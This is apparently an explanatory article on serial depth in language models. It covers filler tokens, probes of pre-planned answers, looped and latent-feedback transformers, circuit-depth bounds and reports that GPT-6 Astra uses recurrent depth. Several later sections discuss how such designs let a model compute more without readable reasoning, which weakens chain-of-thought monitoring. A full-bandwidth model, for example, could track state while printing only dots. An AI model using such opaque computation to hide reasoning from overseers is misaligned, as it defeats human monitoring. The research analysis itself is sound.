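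Some gains from filler don't come from extra work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the problem, Qwen3-235B still benefited in one multiplication test. The filler may instead have changed token positions or how attention spread over the rest of the prompt. Some word lists also made Qwen3.5-397B stop using the short answer format, which reduced its multiplication score almost to zero. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice exams in small open models, with the larger models gaining less. On exam questions that mostly test knowledge, a change in how the model reads the prompt is at least as plausible an explanation as extra calculation.

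### How far ahead a model has worked things out

If a pass can compute several steps internally, a model might already have its answer when it starts to write a chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with a probe on 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason on these tasks. For a vector $H$ in a given layer, the probe computes

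$$\tilde{H} = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((H + e_{\delta})\,A\big)\,B$$

and passes the result to the model's own output matrix. GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU, $A$ and $B$ are trained matrices, and $e_{\delta}$ tells the probe which of the next eight tokens to predict. Without $e_{\delta}$, the researchers could train it to predict the final answer instead, and a similar probe predicted the length of the reasoning.

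When the task was to tell whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times (its parity), the probe gave the right answer a probability of about one half until the count was nearly complete. In Qwen3-32B, that probability was 0.51 one digit before the end and 0.94 after the last digit. The model had seen the whole string in the prompt, but the answer was not detectable in its vectors until it had written out the count. Parity is an extreme case, because transformers rarely learn to compute it in one pass.

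On common-sense questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on nearly all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to answer immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early vectors contain a rough indication of the answer rather than a worked-out plan. The probe may have missed information in a form it could not read, so its accuracy is only a lower limit on what the vectors contain.

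The probe also found little information in the vectors about the steps leading to the answer. For the next two tokens, the smaller model's correct token was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time, but accuracy dropped for later tokens, except on tasks with a very regular written solution. This is compatible with Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme word before it wrote the line, since a line of verse is only a few tokens long.

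The probe was mostly poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be. Its predictions seemed good for parity, but there the length simply depends on the length of the string. In another task, the prompt lists connections that form either one ring or two, and the model must say whether two points are in the same ring. Here the length of the reasoning depends on the route the model has to follow between the points, and the probe could not predict the length reliably.

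## What happens when layers are repeated in a loop

A looped transformer applies some or all of its layers several times within one forward pass. This lengthens the pass without adding weights, which could help a model that would otherwise run out of layers before reaching an answer. Depth and parameter count usually grow together, so researchers can use looped models to separate their effects.

The example of the five cups shows why a loop might suit serial tasks. When helpers combine the swaps in pairs, they perform the same operation in every round on the results of the round before. An ordinary transformer has to learn that operation again for each round because every layer has its own weights, whereas a looped transformer could learn it once and reuse it.

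### Running the same layers again

Let $f$ stand for a stack of $k$ layers. An ordinary model applies $f$ once to the vectors $h^{(0)}$, while a looped model computes

$$h^{(r)} = f\big(h^{(r-1)}\big), \qquad r = 1, \dots, R$$

and makes its prediction from $h^{(R)}$. It stores $k$ layers and performs $kR$ layer applications.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the technical report on a small open model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a simple version. The model sends the vectors through its stack of 22 layers, then through the same stack again, for 44 layer applications. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for the cups, 22 layers are enough for 16 swaps and 44 are enough for 512, provided that training finds suitable weights and that the repeated layers can carry out the same construction.

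The idea dates from 2018, when Dehghani and colleagues repeated a single layer in their Universal Transformer. Geiping and colleagues tried it on a larger scale in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Their model has 3.5 billion parameters and consists of two opening layers, a loop of four layers, and two closing layers. In each iteration, the loop receives the output of the opening layers and the result of the previous iteration, so the original input remains available. With 32 iterations, the model applies layers 132 times using the weights of eight layers.

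Geiping and colleagues randomly varied how many times the model repeated the layers during training, so a user can choose the number after training. Raschka notes that accuracy on HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, levelled off after about eight repetitions, while school arithmetic and programming benefited from more. Geiping and colleagues call their model a proof of concept because they trained only one at this scale.

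Looping saves the memory that extra weights would occupy, but it saves almost no computation. Forty-four layer applications take about as long with repeated weights as with different ones. The key-value cache does not shrink either, because the same layer produces different keys and values each time through the loop. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, which makes many loops impractical on devices with little memory. Nanbeige's developers tried using one cache for both trips through the loop. That halved the cache's size but reduced the benefit of looping, so they kept separate caches.

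### Giving some tokens more repeats

Some designs vary the number of loops from token to token, since a comma may need less computation than the answer to a sum. In the Universal Transformer, a small trained function gives each position a halting probability after every loop. The network adds up these probabilities and stops updating the position once the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the first three probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the position goes through three loops.

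Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, uses a router like the one that assigns tokens to experts, but this router sets how many loops each token gets. In one version, it selects before each loop which tokens will continue. In another, it assigns each token one, two or three loops at the start. The router computes its output from the token's vector, so the same word can get one loop in one sentence and three in another.

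In the experiments that Raschka summarizes, an ordinary transformer beat Mixture-of-Recursions at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. In larger models, Mixture-of-Recursions caught up and was often better, especially with small training budgets. Because Mixture-of-Recursions skips some computation, it can train on more tokens for the same budget, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data.

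Adaptive designs don't always reduce computation in practice. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times and has a learned gate that can select an earlier exit. Raschka found that the published code completes all four loops before it selects an output.

Since these models have a maximum number of loops, the theorem that a forward pass lies in TC0 applies to them as well. Running 48 layers four times is equivalent to running 192 layers with repeated weights. A looped model can escape the bound only if the number of loops grows with the length of the problem. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proved that such a model can simulate $T$ written steps of a chain of thought with $T$ loops.

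### Passing a vector to the next token

Other designs lengthen the computation between one token and the next. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2024, the model uses the vector from its top layer directly as the next input instead of choosing a token, so more information can pass from the top layer back to the first. It can run many such passes before it writes anything. With suitable weights, it could update the arrangement of the cups once per pass and keep it entirely in the vector.

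Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the token and pass the vector along with it. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the token just chosen and $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer vector that led to it, the next input is

$$u_t = W^{H} h_{t-1} \odot \sigma\big(W^{G} e_t\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns every entry into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the token controls what fraction of each entry gets through. These two extra matrix multiplications add less than 1 percent to the computation in a pass.

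Such a model is harder to train than to run, because each position needs the top-layer vector from the position before, while ordinary training handles all positions of a text at once. Wang and colleagues approximate this dependence by running the whole text normally, shifting the top-layer vectors one place to the right, and running the text again with those vectors as extra input. In one experiment, 75 percent of the training batches had a single run, 22 percent had two and 3 percent had three. The loss then stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, but when the three-run batches were left out, the model became unstable if it had to feed vectors back more often than in training.

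Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The researchers also generated text from the same weights with the feedback on and off, and scores on programming and school arithmetic were higher with it on. Each pass has the same number of layers either way, so this gain comes from sending more information between passes. Raschka points out that the researchers did not test whether adding ordinary layers would have had a similar effect on the length of the model's written reasoning.

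Later designs differ mainly in where the vector goes. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) describes models that rescale the previous vector, multiply it by a matrix, and add it to the new token's embedding. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), a layer can also use what the same layer and all deeper ones computed at the previous position.

### More depth with the same parameters

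Saunshi and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether depth helps by itself. They trained small transformers to add lists of three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The table shows the models' accuracy on lists of 32 numbers.

| Different layers | Times through the stack | Layer applications | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 100.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 99.6% |
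| 2 | 1 | 2 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 60.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 96.6% |

Running a single layer twelve times instead of once raised accuracy from zero to almost 100 percent without adding parameters. Replacing the repeated layer with twelve different ones multiplied the parameters by twelve but raised accuracy by only another 0.4 points, so almost all of the improvement on this task came from running more steps.

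The looped layer also performs twelve times as much arithmetic, so the comparison does not separate the effect of serial depth from that of total computation. A single layer wide enough to do the same arithmetic would be a useful control. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks gained very little from extra width when tracking rearrangements of five objects, which suggests that width would not be a good substitute for depth here either. The circuit theorems do not imply that the single layer must fail, since majority gates can add a list of numbers in constant depth.

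Two further tasks gave similar results. On the induction task with several hops, a single layer scored 49 percent at 32 hops, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Running it six times raised the score to 99.5 percent, and six different layers scored 99.6. The other task was a set of symbolic arithmetic problems, with answers from 0 to 6, in which some quantities depended on others. A single layer scored 24.5 percent when run once, 52.3 when run twice, 69.9 when run four times and 73.2 when run eight times. Eight different layers also scored 73.2 percent.

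Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. They compared a 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters with smaller stacks of 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers, looped until they also reached 24 layer applications. The looped models predicted text better than the same small stacks without a loop, but worse than the 24-layer model. On reasoning tasks they came much closer to the 24-layer model and sometimes beat it. Looping helped less on tasks that depend on memorized facts.

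*Beyond Parameters*, another 2025 study, measured memory and reasoning separately. Raschka reports that looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its results on multi-step math problems. Facts have to be stored in the weights, and reusing the same weights does not make room for more facts.

This helps explain why looping does less for ordinary text prediction. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a loss of 3.112 for a model with three layers, 3.055 for the same three layers run twice, and 2.951 for six different layers. Repeating the layers reduced the loss about a third as much as adding three new ones did. The looped model also trained no faster than the six-layer model, at 86,100 tokens per second compared with 88,900, so six different layers would have been the better choice for anyone with enough memory for them.

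*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares three ways of looping a 1-billion-parameter model: repeating the whole stack of layers, repeating the middle of it, and repeating each layer before moving on to the next. All three predicted text better than a model without loops, but they also used more computation, which could have gone toward a larger model or more training text.

*SMELT*, a study from September 2026, controls for this more carefully. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. They use narrower vectors to offset the extra computation, more experts to restore the parameter count, and a cache of comparable size. From curves fitted to models with up to 54 billion parameters, *SMELT* estimates that looping reaches the same loss with 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation. This saving is useful but much smaller than the gains on the small serial tasks, and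 it is based on average loss, which serial problems affect little.

The published scores of Nanbeige4.2-3B don't show how much its loop contributed. The base model got 92.7 percent on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, and its unlooped predecessor got 85.9 percent, but the developers had also changed the training data. The new corpus of 28 trillion tokens was larger and of higher quality, with a greater share of mathematics, code and synthetic questions. The developers based their choice of two passes on a more direct comparison. A second pass kept about 75 percent of what they call the token efficiency of a standard transformer and gave what they describe as a significant gain in capacity. Further passes added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* also reports that a model trained with the loop from the beginning did much better than an ordinary model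 converted to a looped one later.

### Counting the steps in a pass

The number of layers is a rough measure of depth, because layers differ between designs and each contains many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count steps made up of simple operations. An operation can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. Operations that don't need each other's results can happen in the same step, so adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps.

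One example is a small network that takes one number as input, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. A unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights at the same time, adds the products in two rounds, and applies ReLU, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps because it repeats the multiplication and addition without ReLU. The total is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$. With a thousand units in each hidden layer instead of four, the two sums would take ten rounds each and the total would be 25, so making the network 250 times as wide would less than triple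 its depth.

Nine is an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and isn't enormously larger than the network. Without the size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table could compute the same function. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, but any circuit that meets these conditions gives an upper bound. The researchers obtained the following bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

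| Model | Layers | Bound | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most layers attend only to nearby tokens. In the 1B model, four of the 26 layers attend to the entire text, and each needs two more steps when the text doubles, which accounts for the term $8\log_2 T$.

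A typical layer of the 1B model takes 169 steps, including 71 for attention, 28 for the MLP and 68 for rescaling the vectors. Few people would regard rescaling as reasoning, so the total is a poor guide to how many useful inferences a pass can make in a row.

The count also depends on the rules used. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count any function of two 32-bit values as one step and do much of the rescaling in parallel with other work. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of 4,490. The count is still useful for comparing designs, as long as the rules stay the same.

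### How depth grows in different designs

Both groups want to know how much sequential computation a model can do without putting it into words, so they measure the longest path between readable tokens. The table shows how the length of this path grows with the number of layers $L$, the vector width $D$ and the number of tokens $T$.

| Design | Growth of the longest path |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
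| The same stack looped $R$ times | $R\,L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Top-layer vector fed back for $C$ passes | $C\,L(\log T + \log D)$ |

For Gemma 3 1B, running every layer twice would raise the bound from 4,490 to about 9,000. Feeding the top-layer vector back in, as Coconut does, would raise it to about 4.5 million over a thousand passes. Some recurrent layers have a smaller effect. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba, a recurrent design, normally carries a state from token to token, but that an equivalent parallel calculation is only moderately deeper than a transformer.

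In a looped model, layers at different depths could share one set of cached keys and values. The first layer at a new token could then read what a much deeper layer had computed at an earlier token. Information could move back down the network without passing through text, so the longest path would grow with the number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues warn about this variant, which Geiping and colleagues had also proposed.

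The two ways of measuring depth give different answers for the full-bandwidth design. Wang and colleagues state that it adds no depth as the text gets longer, because generating $T$ tokens takes on the order of $TL$ layer applications in sequence with or without the feedback. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a very large increase in depth. Both are right, because they count different things. In an ordinary model, the computation must pass through a readable token after every $L$ layer applications. In a full-bandwidth model, the vector provides a second path that bypasses the tokens, so the entire sequence counts as one unreadable computation. In principle, such a model could keep track of the cups on lists of every length while printing only a row of dots, which an ordinary transformer cannot do with filler tokens.

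Standard models have become deeper only slowly. Sheffield and colleagues calculated their version of the measure for open-weight models and found that it closely follows the number of layers and has grown little over recent years. For a standard transformer it is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\big)$$

With 60 layers, vectors of 8,000 entries and a text of a million tokens, this comes to 5,340 steps. Doubling the width adds 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers adds 5,340. Across the open models, depth rose roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues project that depth will grow 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

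Two recent models stand out for their depth as Sheffield and colleagues measure it. Recurrent layers make Kimi-K3 deeper than a standard transformer with the same number of layers, and Sheffield and colleagues think this difference is real. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure is mostly an artifact. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice runs a long series of rescaling steps on just 16 numbers. These add 12,200 steps to the total but contain no learned weights, so they can hardly do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

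### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. The report caused a dispute because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a model that can do more within a forward pass needs to write out less of its reasoning.

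OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said publicly that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He promised more details later, but did not say in this statement whether Astra repeats layers, how many it has or how often it might run them.

In the Fortune article "Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses 'recurrent depth'?", Kahn (2026) presents the looping as fact. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would amount to a confirmation, but Kahn paraphrases the researchers rather than quoting them. Raschka, writing about a week after the release, thought it highly likely that Astra uses loops but stressed that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. In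 November, Sheffield and colleagues still described looping as something Astra may use.

Pachocki's statement fits several designs. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the number), Astra could have 200 different layers, 100 that it runs twice, 50 that it runs four times, or 100 ordinary layers with no loop. Its shorter reasoning does not show whether it loops layers either. Raschka notes that Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but Sol needs far fewer than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, and nobody has suggested that looping explains that difference.

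The statement compares Astra with GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still satisfy the statement.

### If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4

Astra is far more capable than GPT-4, and in some areas it improved greatly on its immediate predecessor. Raschka cites Astra's score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99.9 percent came from a setup with OpenAI's features for managing long contexts. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup of ARC Prize, which runs the test.

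If Pachocki is right, models have not become much deeper since GPT-4, so a large increase in depth cannot explain their progress. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal without becoming much deeper. Evidently, models could become much better with a forward pass about as deep as GPT-4's.

However, doubling the number of layers could still matter, depending on the task. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula implies that going from 61 layers to 122 raises the number of cup swaps a model can track from 16,384 to about 537 million. On a task that takes one layer per step and has no parallel shortcut, doubling the layers only doubles the number of steps. Chains of facts stored in the weights are closer to this case. Astra's success with some four- and five-hop questions in informal trials is therefore roughly what extra depth might produce. The same success would be expected if the model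 had stored the same facts in both early and late layers, which could result from more training or more parameters.

Several other changes between GPT-4 and Astra could each have raised Astra's scores without a deeper forward pass. More parameters let a model store more facts and procedures. More training data can also have a large effect, as Chinchilla's lead over Gopher showed. Reinforcement learning teaches models to find errors and try again, and it may also teach them to use their layers better. If GPT-4 built on earlier results in only half of its layers, as experiments suggest for one Llama model, a successor that did so in all of them would have twice the effective depth with the same number of layers.

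Chain of thought complicates the comparison most. GPT-4 came out before OpenAI trained models to reason at length, whereas Astra writes long reasoning, uses tools and acts over many steps. Astra runs very many forward passes on a test like ARC-AGI-3, so its score is little evidence of what one pass can do. Giving both models the same new questions and requiring an immediate answer would be fairer, though even that would not separate the effect of depth from the effects of parameters and training.

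Switching off Astra's loops, if it has any, would not show OpenAI how much they contribute. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, a three-layer model trained to run its layers twice had a loss of 3.055. Its loss rose to 5.685 when it ran them once and to 3.288 when it ran them three times. An ordinary three-layer model had a loss of 3.112, so most of the increase to 5.685 came from using the weights in a way they had not been trained for. A proper test would need a second model without loops, trained on the same data with the same number of parameters and the same computation. *SMELT* is the closest published equivalent. If its estimated savings of 6.8 to 18 percent carried over to Astra, looping would account for a modest part of the improvement. Raschka also holds this view and mainly credits better training methods and data.
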